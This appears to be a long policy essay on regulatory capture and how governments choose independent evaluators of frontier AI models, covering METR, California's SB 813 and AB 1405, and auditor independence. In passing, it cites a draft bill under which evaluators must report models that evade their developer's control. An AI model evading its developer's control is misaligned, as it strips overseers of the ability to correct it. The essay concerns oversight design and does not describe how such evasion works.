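In California, the safety community's role in SB 1047 was public, as was the opposition to the bill. The legislature heard both sides, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. In the same month he signed laws on election deepfakes, which are a present harm. A captured government would be unlikely to reject the community's preferred bill while acting on other people's concerns.

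Under President Biden, the community had good access to the White House. Jason Matheny oversaw policy on technology and national security there before he became head of RAND. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in drafting Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to report on the training and testing of their most powerful models. But the order also told agencies to act on discrimination, workers' rights and consumer protection. The White House had published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights a year before the order, so the administration's policy already included the alternative that scholars of present harms wanted.

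Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It is very hard to argue that the safety community has captured his White House, whose officials and allies publicly attack the community's main philosophy. The community could still have influence at lower levels of government. The administration kept the US AI Safety Institute under a new name, and in its July 2025 AI plan directed it to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. But this is not good evidence of the community's influence, because defence officials had their own reasons to worry about weapons.

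Britain is a stronger case. Politico wrote in 2023 that researchers linked to effective altruism "largely dominate" the country's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The government held the first AI safety summit that November and founded an institute to test models for severe risks. But the institute cannot make rules, and its staff are doing the job ministers gave them when they concentrate on severe risks. A charge of capture therefore has to be that ministers defined that job too narrowly without considering other views, which they had access to. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?*, a House of Lords committee called fears of human extinction exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems. The committee also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. In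 2025 ministers renamed the body the AI Security Institute and kept its focus on serious risks. The public record does not show how they weighed the committee's warning.

In the European Union, Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote the code of practice for the most powerful models, which gave the safety community a clear way to influence the drafters. The drafters gave large-scale discrimination a lesser place, as one would expect if they had come to share that community's priorities. But companies also had reason to want fewer duties concerning fundamental rights, and their own frameworks already covered most of the dangers that the code kept. The final list therefore does not establish whether either group influenced the drafters, or which one did. The drafters' working notes might help, if they recorded who argued for the change and how the others replied.

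## Institutional checks and their record

The EU drafters' notes could help an investigator only after the code was finished. Governments also try to prevent capture in advance, mostly with rules designed for material capture, and these rules can miss a shared way of thinking. On an ethics form, an official lists her shares, gifts and family ties. In the battery agency example, every official could have completed the form honestly without revealing that they all filed fires under "cell defect".

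### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period temporarily bars former officials from lobbying their old colleagues, which reduces what a company gains by hiring them. According to Public Citizen's *Slowing the Federal Revolving Door*, "senior" officials in the US executive branch must wait a year before lobbying their former agencies, and "very senior" officials must wait two years before lobbying anyone in the executive branch.

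Some federal employees apparently accept lower pay to avoid post-employment restrictions and protect their prospects in industry. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) examined payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found unusually many base salaries just below the threshold above which the restrictions apply, mainly at agencies with broad regulatory powers.

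According to the economists' estimates, summarised by Drexel LeBow, a business school, abolishing all the revolving-door restrictions would make regulators almost 3% more lenient and save companies about $340 million a year in compliance costs. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) raises the worry that tighter rules would deter talented people from public service. The estimated loss of labour is only 0.14%, but even so small a loss could include an agency's best specialists.

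Cooling-off periods do little about cognitive capture, because they restrict an official's next job and cannot change where she trained or worked before. Kwak thinks longer periods might somewhat weaken her identification with the industry, but he has no measurements.

### Rotation and the cost of distance

Some agencies rotate staff between companies every few years so that nobody supervises the same people for too long. Starling Insights reports that the Federal Reserve and the OCC rotate the managers who oversee large banks every five years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another American bank supervisor, rotated its lead examiners but not the managers above them. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) urged it to rotate the managers too. The GAO had found managers overriding examiners' assessments without consulting them.

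*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) provides good evidence on rotation from loan officers' reports on borrowers at a commercial bank. Officers tended to hide bad news that reflected badly on their own judgment. When they expected a colleague to take over the borrower soon, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news, because it would hurt their careers more if the successor found the problem first. A bank examiner who has given a company good marks for years has a similar reason to hide bad news. But rotation makes reports more accurate only if the successor can see the problem, and a successor who learned the same mistaken theory of risk will approve whatever the previous examiner did.

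Regulators also lose knowledge when they rotate examiners. An examiner may need a year or more to understand a large bank, and under a five-year rule she leaves a few years later. Evidence from American bank examinations suggests that examiners learn from being close to a bank. Ratings by examiners based at least 50 miles away depart about 15% less from a statistical model's predictions than ratings by nearer examiners. Learning things that the model leaves out is a better explanation for this difference than favouritism, because examining a bank on site makes a difference mainly when the bank is privately held and outsiders know little about it.

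The main trade-off in preventing capture is between expertise and independence. The people who know a field best usually trained in it, worked in it and have friends in it, and a government that excludes them will have officials who are independent but easy to mislead. Choosing evaluators for AI companies involves the same difficulty. Reiss proposes that scholars study when closeness serves the public. That is sensible, but an agency has to set its rules before such research is complete. It could reasonably let the people closest to a company gather the facts and have others, with different careers, make the decision.

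### Separating promotion from regulation

Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, and Japan did the same in 2012, when it created a nuclear regulator outside the economy ministry. Separation changes an agency's goals and budget. Its officials no longer have to protect the industry's growth, and people who want that growth have to argue for it openly.

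The American offshore oil regulator, the Minerals Management Service, both collected the government's oil revenue and oversaw safety. The government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, cites research by Carrigan that traces much of the agency's friendliness to industry to voters and legislators, who had given it potentially incompatible aims. Separating those aims is a fair remedy for that problem, but it could not change the inspectors' personal ties to the industry. One employee said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that "they grew up in the same towns" as the people they inspected.

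Some economists would also divide the regulation of one industry among several agencies. If each agency holds only part of the information, a company has to win over all of them, which costs more. McCarty's work on complexity suggests keeping regulation in one agency for a field like finance. When officials know too little, splitting them up leaves each agency with fewer experts and makes it more dependent on the industry.

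Overlapping agencies at least allow comparison. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, and the federal supervisors downgrade banks' ratings about twice as often. Without the overlap, nobody would have known that state supervisors were more lenient, although the comparison doesn't explain why. The case for separating the promotion of a technology from its regulation rests only on argument and a handful of histories. In these histories, a disaster or scandal usually changed many other things at the same time, which makes the effect of the separation hard to isolate.

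### Expertise inside the agency

An agency that employs its own specialists depends less on companies to interpret the facts. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, cited by Moss and Carpenter, compared three American public health agencies with the bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies had built their own scientific competence and were more independent of the industries they regulated. They also differ from the bureau in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

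Azgad-Tromer and Talley (2017), in *The Utility of Finance*, measured the effect of a small dose of training. American states have public utility commissions that set the prices of gas and electricity, and in doing so decide what return a utility's shareholders may earn. A standard formula in finance, the capital asset pricing model, puts the return that investors require at

safe interest rate + β × (expected market return − safe interest rate),

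where β measures how strongly the company's shares move with the market. If the safe rate is 3%, the market is expected to return 9% and β is 0.5, the answer is 6%. In nearly a thousand decisions from 2005 to 2016, commissions allowed much more than such calculations implied, and the figures clustered around round numbers, especially 10%.

From 2008, an annual workshop for commissioners and their staff included six hours of finance. Commissions that sent someone after this change allowed returns about half a percentage point lower. Commissions chose whether to attend, so those that did may already have differed from the others. Azgad-Tromer and Talley partly address this by comparing these commissions with ones that attended only before 2008, when the workshop taught no finance. Talley taught the course himself, which is a reason for some caution about the result.

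One inexpensive day of teaching apparently changed decisions involving large sums of money. But the trained commissions did not become significantly better at matching returns to each utility's risk, as the formula requires. They may have learned mainly that returns were too high, rather than how to calculate them. Training also gives outside experts a way to influence an agency. Here the lesson came from academic finance, the field whose theories had reassured bank supervisors before 2008, and Azgad-Tromer and Talley judge the commissions by that field's formula.

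Specialists on the staff therefore need to be loyal to something besides the field that trained them. Identifying strongly as supervisors seemed to protect the Dutch officials from the effects of their industry ties, and McCarty recommends career paths and education that are separate from the industry. No study yet shows that an agency can deliberately create such an identity.

### Consumer advocates and tripartism

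Because companies can afford to attend every hearing and households rarely attend any, 33 American states have set up public offices to represent consumers before the utility commissions. These offices see everything a utility files and can call their own witnesses and appeal to the courts, but they do not decide cases. In 2009 a typical office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1–2 million.

*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) analysed all 1,349 major reviews of electricity rates between 1980 and 2007. Commissions in states with a consumer advocate allowed returns 0.45 percentage points lower on average, which cut a utility's operating income by about $7.9 million, or 3.7%. Utilities in those states also asked for fewer reviews. States that wanted tougher regulation may have been more likely to create an advocate, and the statistical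 methods used to adjust for this depend on assumptions. Still, the study is among the best measurements of any remedy for capture.

A case from Illinois suggests that advocates can change how a commission thinks as well as how hard it bargains. In 2006 the utility Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11%. The Citizens Utility Board, the consumers' advocate, hired an expert who valued the company by a different method and arrived at a much lower figure. The commission's own staff recommended 10.19%. The commissioners commented on the value of the advocate's approach and allowed 10.045%. They had to weigh the advocate's evidence because a court can overturn a decision that has no reasonable basis in the record.

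A lower return is not always in the public interest, since a utility that earns too little may neglect its power lines. Advocates can also lengthen proceedings, and they favour some consumers over others. Residential rates fell relative to business rates, perhaps because the politicians who appoint most advocates need residents' votes.

Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, proposed giving public interest groups more power. They observed that conditions that help a regulator and a company learn to cooperate, such as repeated dealings, also encourage capture. Rotating officials and strictly limiting their discretion reduce capture but make cooperation harder. Under tripartism, a public interest group joins the regulator and the company as a third party. It sees the same information and can take a violator to court if the regulator does not. Other groups can compete for its place,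 so a company that wins over one group may soon face another. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that some forms of capture are desirable, because closeness can produce cooperation that leaves the public better off.

Some elements of tripartism already exist. American environmental laws let citizens sue polluters, and American insurance regulators have a committee on which consumer representatives give their views (NAIC, *Consumer Liaison Committee*, 2026), though a forum for discussion is much weaker than a right to sue. The case for full tripartism rests on game theory and political philosophy. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that this case underrates how subtly interest groups exert influence. The objection is stronger for cognitive capture, because a third party with the same training as the regulator will not notice what they both take for granted. The third party may also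 bring a narrow view of its own.

### Rival advisers and devil's advocates

An agency can choose advisers from opposing schools of thought, so that they are less likely to make the same errors. Kwak suggests that boards of outside academics review an agency's data and methods. The main evidence for this remedy comes from experiments on small groups.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. In most groups, each member received only part of the information, and that part favored a worse candidate. The members of these groups could identify the best candidate only by pooling what they knew.

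| Members' opinions before the discussion | Number of groups | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and nobody was right | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member was right | 42 | 62% |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong, because it made people share more of what they knew. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed. But 38% of the groups with a member who was right from the start still chose badly, so an agency that appoints one good dissenter cannot assume that the others will listen.

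Officials who agree cannot sincerely disagree on request, so some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) compared assigned and real disagreement among 201 employees and managers. Real disagreement was better at stopping groups from looking only for evidence that supported their first choice. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), a devil's advocate made groups whose members already held different views less likely to keep putting money into a losing option. A devil's advocate therefore seems a poor substitute for real dissent but may be a useful addition to it.

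A simpler technique is to have people argue against their own position. Kwak cites an experiment in which participants playing the two sides of a lawsuit had to list the weaknesses of their own case, which removed their self-serving bias. An agency could ask its staff to do this before every major decision at almost no cost.

All these experiments were short, and the participants did not have to go on regulating an industry together. Rice Business describes research on real companies that found disagreement among senior managers about strategy led to worse decisions and poorer performance. The managers came to distrust one another and stopped listening. Advisers from rival schools could do the same, especially if they disagree about values, which pooling information would not resolve. An agency could limit the damage by asking them for written answers to specific questions and leaving the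 decision to officials.

### Citizen panels and published assumptions

Citizens' panels are a check on which questions regulators consider. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, a public body, asked a panel of ordinary people to question experts on gene technology and write a report. Parliament then kept genetic engineering of animals out of a research programme, as the panel had recommended. Like the Cambridge board, the Danish panel showed that people without training can deal with a technical subject if they have time to study it. Whether such panels reduce capture is disputed, because nobody can say what Denmark or Cambridge would have decided without one. Panels also take months. Whoever writes their instructions can exclude the questions that experts have overlooked, so a panel meant to check how an agency frames an issue should be free to change its own instructions.

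Officials can also make a frame visible by publishing the assumptions in their models. Showing how far an assumption would have to change before the decision changed is more useful than only listing the assumptions, because readers can overlook a list, as they could with the estimate for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

Suppose the battery agency believes that defective cells cause 90% of fire deaths, that factory tests would prevent half of those, and that keeping packs away from bedrooms would prevent 30% of all fire deaths. Tests would then prevent 45% of deaths and be the better remedy. If cells cause only 40% of deaths, tests would prevent 20%, and keeping packs away from bedrooms would be better. The two remedies are equal when cells cause 60% of deaths, so an official needs to find out whether the true share is above or below that figure, whatever she believed before.

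Since 2003, the White House has asked agencies to test how much their conclusions depend on their main assumptions. This is a promising remedy for cognitive capture because it requires no finding about anyone's motives, but its effect on decisions is still disputed. Companies may also refuse to share models that they regard as trade secrets, and a party with a large staff can overwhelm the agency by disputing every published assumption, as in Wagner's account of information capture.

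### Courts and central review

Courts can strike down an agency decision that lacks good reasons, as one did in 1985 when it blocked the outdoor test of modified bacteria. Moss and Carpenter report the legal scholar Elizabeth Magill's view that judges with lifetime posts are harder to capture than regulators and that courts hear weak parties as well as strong ones. But courts review decisions late, and only if someone with the legal right to sue does so. Judges are also poorly placed to notice a bad technical assumption that both sides accept. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the general practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, which the OCC had relied on in its dispute over late fees. Courts will now check agencies' legal claims more closely, but the ruling does not make judges better at checking scientific claims.

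In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews major rules before agencies issue them and asks whether the benefits justify the costs. The legal scholars Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue that OIRA is hard for any one industry to capture because it deals with every industry, and that its staff have different professional ties from agency staff. They would extend its review to cases where an agency has failed to act. This would help against corrosive capture, which leads to too little regulation and which Moss and Carpenter consider more common today than industry's use of regulation to keep out competitors.

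Neither kind of review has a measured effect on capture comparable to the figures for consumer advocates. Central review also carries two risks. OIRA answers to the president, so it can impose political wishes in the name of analysis. Its staff also all use cost-benefit analysis, which deals badly with harms that are hard to price. If they undervalue such a harm, they will repeat the mistake when reviewing rules from many agencies.

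### Manufactured doubt

Most of these remedies give dissenters a hearing, and companies can exploit that. In 1969 an executive at the American tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". The industry kept paying for research and publicity to make the link between smoking and cancer look uncertain long after the evidence was strong. An agency that insisted on a panel with equal numbers from each side would have helped the industry. If 95 of 100 qualified researchers accept a finding, such a panel gives half its seats to the 5% who doubt it.

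Counting experts is not enough, because the 95 may share a mistake. It is better to ask whether the critics identify an error that others can check. Only seven academics signed the warning about value at risk, but they identified such an error. A party that only calls for more research gives officials nothing to test.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, lets scientists with a conflict of interest share what they know with its expert groups but bars them from judging whether a substance causes cancer. A panel can also ask critics to state in advance what evidence would change their minds, and publish a minority opinion together with the majority's reply. Readers can then see that the panel considered the objection without assuming that it had equal support. These measures are better at exposing paid doubt than at dealing with weak but sincerely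 held views, because conflict-of-interest rules do not exclude people who have no conflict.

### How well agencies resist capture

Moss and Carpenter conclude that many agencies have "surprisingly strong immune systems" and can keep out the worst forms of capture. They suspect that most agencies suffer only weak capture, if any, and that their rules still do more good than harm. They credit existing checks, including public comment, the courts, central review and the press.

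Part of their evidence is that famous cases have not held up when re-examined. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and a colleague found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. The stations had no need to, because every major group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision. In a study of mine safety, political appointees and public attention after accidents affected enforcement, as well as industry influence.

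These cases are good reasons to distrust casual accusations of capture, but they are weaker evidence that the checks work, since an agency may have escaped capture because nobody tried very hard to capture it. Moss and Carpenter say that the existing protections may be more effective than people assume, "particularly against conventional forms of capture", and their definition of capture requires an industry that intends to bend the rules. An agency could resist every bribe, threat and job offer without ever questioning what its experts had taught it.

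## Choosing evaluators for AI companies

Anyone who tests an AI company's models needs to understand them nearly as well as the company does. Most people with that knowledge work in the industry, have left it recently or belong to the AI safety community, so a government that wants outside tests has to rely on people whose independence somebody will question. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has given frontier AI companies until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

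### What evaluators do and why they are scarce

Third-party evaluators do two kinds of work. Some measure a model, for instance by testing whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or how well its safeguards hold. Others audit the company, checking whether it follows its own safety framework and the law. An accounting firm could learn to audit a company's procedures fairly quickly. Measuring a model is harder for outsiders to learn, because the evaluator has to know how developers train such systems and how a test can miss an ability the model has.

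Few people outside the companies get that practice, and the companies also decide who may see a model before its release. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI Capabilities*, a critique from an advocacy group, points out that evaluators depend on the companies for access, timing and the terms of confidentiality agreements. It adds that the chief executive of METR has said that METR's work so far has not provided meaningful oversight.

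Torchbearer Community also argues that outside tests shift the burden of proof, because outsiders must show that a model is dangerous when the company should have to show that it is safe. This is a good objection to voluntary tests, but a law could put the burden back on the company. The MONITOR Act, a new Senate bill, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. One reply to *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, defends evaluators because their work often helped get existing regulations passed. If so, evaluators have had some influence on the rules that create demand for their services.

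### The dispute over METR

METR investigated the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism and to the companies they would police. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Benton had also just left Anthropic's safety team for METR. METR says it takes no funding from frontier companies, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

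These are good answers to a charge of material capture, but they are weaker against the influences Kwak describes, which begin before an appointment. Christiano led research at OpenAI until 2021, then founded the group from which METR grew, and in 2024 became head of safety at the US government's AI institute. His career illustrates how small the field is. But ties only create an opportunity for influence, and Curi does not report any claim that they changed a finding.

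The two complaints also imply opposite biases, since an evaluator close to effective altruism might exaggerate a danger and one close to OpenAI might play it down. Both complaints could still be true on different questions. An agency could check by having METR and an evaluator with neither tie test the same model without seeing each other's conclusions, and then comparing the results.

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. They are probably right, and that is a reason to use these people, but it doesn't show that they are independent. A White House official went further, saying that the companies have the most expertise and that "these people are not 12-year-olds." But outside evaluators are needed because expertise alone is not enough.

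Evaluators who trained together may also leave out the same things. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, said that many evaluations do not measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its responses vary from prompt to prompt. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so Syphard has an interest in criticising other people's, but anyone can check published evaluations for the gaps he named.

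### Who hires, who pays and who grants access

How much a personal tie matters depends partly on whether the evaluator also needs the company's goodwill. By late 2026 governments had adopted or proposed five main arrangements for choosing evaluators.

| Arrangement | Who hires | Who pays | Who grants access | Whose assumptions define the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute (Britain, United States) | The government | Taxpayers | The company, by agreement | The institute's staff |
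| Government evaluators inside companies (SAFE AI Act draft) | The government | Presumably taxpayers | The law | The new regulator |
| Licensed independent verification organisation (California) | The company | The company | The company | The evaluator, under criteria set by the state |
| Auditor chosen by the company (White House deadline) | The company | The company | The company | Largely the company's own framework |
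| Expert panel (European Union) | The European Commission | Mostly taxpayers | The law | The experts and the AI Office |

*Government institutes.* A guest on a Lawfare podcast counted ten government-backed AI safety offices around the world, of which only the EU AI Office is a regulator. The British and American institutes therefore test models mostly because companies let them. They employ their own staff but are still part of the AI field. In 2024, Britain's institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to direct its research.

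Government staff are also exposed to political pressure. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. The centre's name is apparently a new one for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This risk differs from cognitive capture, but giving way to a president would make an evaluator as little use to the public as giving way to a company.

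*Government evaluators inside companies.* In November 2026 three members of the House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check AI companies' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft that followed would put government evaluators inside the companies, under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

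This arrangement is the strongest of the five on access, since a company could not punish a critical evaluator by shutting her out. It is probably the weakest on relationships, because evaluators would work inside the company, as did the bank supervisor who told a visitor from Washington "I'm one of you". Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though, as usual, some knowledge would be lost. Washenko (2026) reports a similar proposal, the Assure Act, in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. Its auditors would come from outside organisations, so they might lack even a government career to offset the influence of daily contact with the company.

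California passed the first law on licensed independent verification organisations, SB 813, in September 2026. The idea came from Fathom, an AI policy non-profit that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists as the bill's source. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to designate organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Companies do not have to use these organisations. A company that does may pay them at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result of the assessment.

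According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have let the attorney general designate the organisations and required courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if one of them had certified its model. That presumption would have made a certificate very valuable and given companies a strong reason to look for the easiest one to get. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in a lawsuit but does not decide the outcome.

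Applicants propose their own metrics and methods. BSA (2026), a software trade association that opposed SB 813, objected that the law does not require applicants to show that anyone has independently validated these methods, or to have a minimum level of experience. BSA would prefer companies to assess themselves, so it had its own reasons to oppose outside audits. Its objection is still sound, because the state could license a well-run organisation whose tests miss the danger. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law, although OpenAI is a member of BSA.

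*Auditors chosen by the company.* The White House has told companies to hire auditors. Illinois has gone further and now legally requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026).

Letting a company choose its auditor can do harm even if every auditor is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a serious fault and that each of five auditors has a 20% chance of missing it. If an agency picks one at random, the fault escapes notice 20% of the time. If the company can find out in advance what each would conclude, and their mistakes are independent, it can get a clean report whenever at least one of them would miss the fault. The probability of that is

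1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

If all five auditors use the same methods and always make the same mistakes, shopping around does not help the company, and the figure stays at 20%. But then hiring a second auditor would not help the public either.

There is good evidence from another field that this can be fixed. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned environmental auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. None of the arrangements in which an AI company pays its evaluators seems to work this way. The result may only partly apply to AI, because most tests of AI models lack the kind of agreed standard that pollution readings have.

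Anthropic has proposed something in between. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and companies could pay them, but again not based on their findings. Evaluators would have to report within 72 hours any imminent risk they found from biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that evade their developer's control. The companies' own frameworks already emphasise these dangers, so a payment rule that looks strict would not change how the problem is defined. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, makes a different criticism, that the draft would arguably make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

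By contrast, the advocacy group ARI and a coalition of other organisations asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits against standards that the government sets (ARI, 2026).

*Expert panels.* Under the AI Act, the European Commission appoints a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI companies. The panel can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, and the AI Office can demand access to the model and appoint experts to evaluate it, so the company has no say in who they are. But many independent experts are academics, and those who study frontier models may need a company's cooperation for their other research, as Zingales found with economists and corporate data. The code of practice also lets companies propose the thresholds against which the panel may test their models.

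Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review one another's models. No other evaluator can offer both a rival's expertise and its motive to find faults. But Curi reports that some people think the companies compete too fiercely to allow such reviews.

### Three draft eligibility rules

Some people in Washington apparently want to settle the dispute over METR by deciding who may apply. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), a LessWrong post from November 2026, describes three conditions that a federal law might set for independent verification organisations. Its author, who works in AI safety and strongly opposes the idea, heard the conditions in conversation with people involved in writing bills, but could not name those people or share a draft. The conditions may never appear in a bill, but they are worth examining because many people would think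 of them first.

According to ethanelasky, these conditions might exclude METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all known for work on AI safety, though not every condition would apply to each of them. Whoever pitched the idea argued that an evaluator funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, would be better than METR.

Requiring evaluators to be for-profit organisations would exclude non-profits such as METR and Transluce, and with them many of the people whom critics associate with effective altruism. This is a crude remedy for shared beliefs, because the same people could start a company and keep their beliefs. The requirement would also exclude universities, which California's law expressly allows.

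A for-profit evaluator has to please a very small number of customers. Suppose it has five clients who each pay $2 million a year, and its costs, mostly salaries, come to $8.5 million. It makes a profit of $1.5 million, but if one client leaves, it loses $500,000. Banning fees that depend on the evaluation's result would not help much, since a client can hire another evaluator the next year. Investors also bring ties to AI companies. Sam Altman, for example, ran the startup investor Y Combinator before he ran OpenAI full time.

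*Evaluators may not hire people who have recently left a frontier company.* This rule addresses identity and relationships. Unlike an ordinary cooling-off period, it would apply to a person's last job, where she learned how people at the company think. Someone who had just left Anthropic would have to wait before joining METR, even if she held no Anthropic shares.

A waiting period for former AI company staff may not achieve much. The Dutch supervisors' attachment to the financial sector did not fade with their years at the agency, so a year away from an AI company may not change how someone sees it. Her knowledge would go out of date much sooner. If a company releases a major model every six months, a tester who waits a year is two models behind. Letting former staff test any company except their old employer would waste less of their expertise. A former Anthropic researcher could evaluate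 OpenAI's models straight away. She might still share assumptions common to the whole industry, but a general waiting period would not remove those either.

*Evaluators may not take money from funders tied to a frontier company.* This rule addresses material influence and is the easiest of the three to defend. An evaluator that depends on one donor has reason to avoid findings that would hurt that donor's investments. But Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic, so the rule could exclude everyone who receives money from Coefficient Giving, which would be a large loss.

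The rule would also be inconsistent with a federal law that let companies pay their evaluators, as California's does. An evaluator could lose its licence for taking a grant from an Anthropic shareholder but keep it while being paid by Anthropic itself. A rule could address both kinds of funding by having companies pay into a common fund and an agency assign the work.

None of the three covers what an evaluator tests for. A for-profit organisation with no recent company staff and no tied donors could still copy its tests from the companies' frameworks, and an agency that relied on it would learn about the risks the companies already had in mind. ethanelasky worries instead that an official licence would let companies pass over the most capable evaluator without anyone blaming them. That seems right, and it would hold even for a voluntary licence.

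### What California has to decide

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom had requested, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the report called third-party risk assessments "essential" and proposed legal protection for evaluators like that given to cybersecurity testers.

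*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, discusses how to put this into practice under SB 53. The law leaves companies to design their own precautions, because they hold much of the expertise, and lets government bodies check the companies' claims. Officials now have to decide which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and which incident reports to deal with first. Singer and colleagues expect these early choices to shape how California manages AI risks for years, much as Haas would predict. They also say the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

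The level of detail in a company's framework matters most for evaluators, because an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can be only as strict as that framework. If the company has promised to keep a named capability below a stated level, the auditor can find that it failed, but almost anything will satisfy a promise of suitable safeguards.

The report itself shows how people move around this field. Of its 13 writers, one has since joined Anthropic, two have joined Coefficient Giving and one works for California's Office of Emergency Services. One of the five advisers is now at OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, which all came after the work, so they are not evidence of bias. But a state that wanted advice on verification would have found few people who had never worked in the field and never would.

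California's second audit law, AB 1405, sets independence standards for auditors. The digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that earlier versions barred an auditor from assessing a company that had employed her in the previous 12 months, and from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. The final law bars her from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit. It also forbids audits by anyone with an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair her independence. This general test is more flexible and covers marriages and friendships, which the fixed bars did not, but the state agency has to judge each case, which takes staff. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported that running an earlier version would cost $5–10 million a year.

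Under SB 813, the same agency must write the criteria for verification organisations by January 2028. It must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, the two groups that critics accuse of capturing regulators. It has to consult consumer groups, unions and other outsiders only "as appropriate". The agency is free to give these outsiders seats in the working groups, or to ask every applicant to list the risks that its tests do not cover.

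The White House's deadline comes a year before California has to publish its criteria and two years before AB 1405 requires the state to open its register of auditors. By then the first auditors will have methods, clients and a track record. The agency may find it easiest to write criteria that fit what those auditors already do, as lawmakers did with the companies' safety frameworks.
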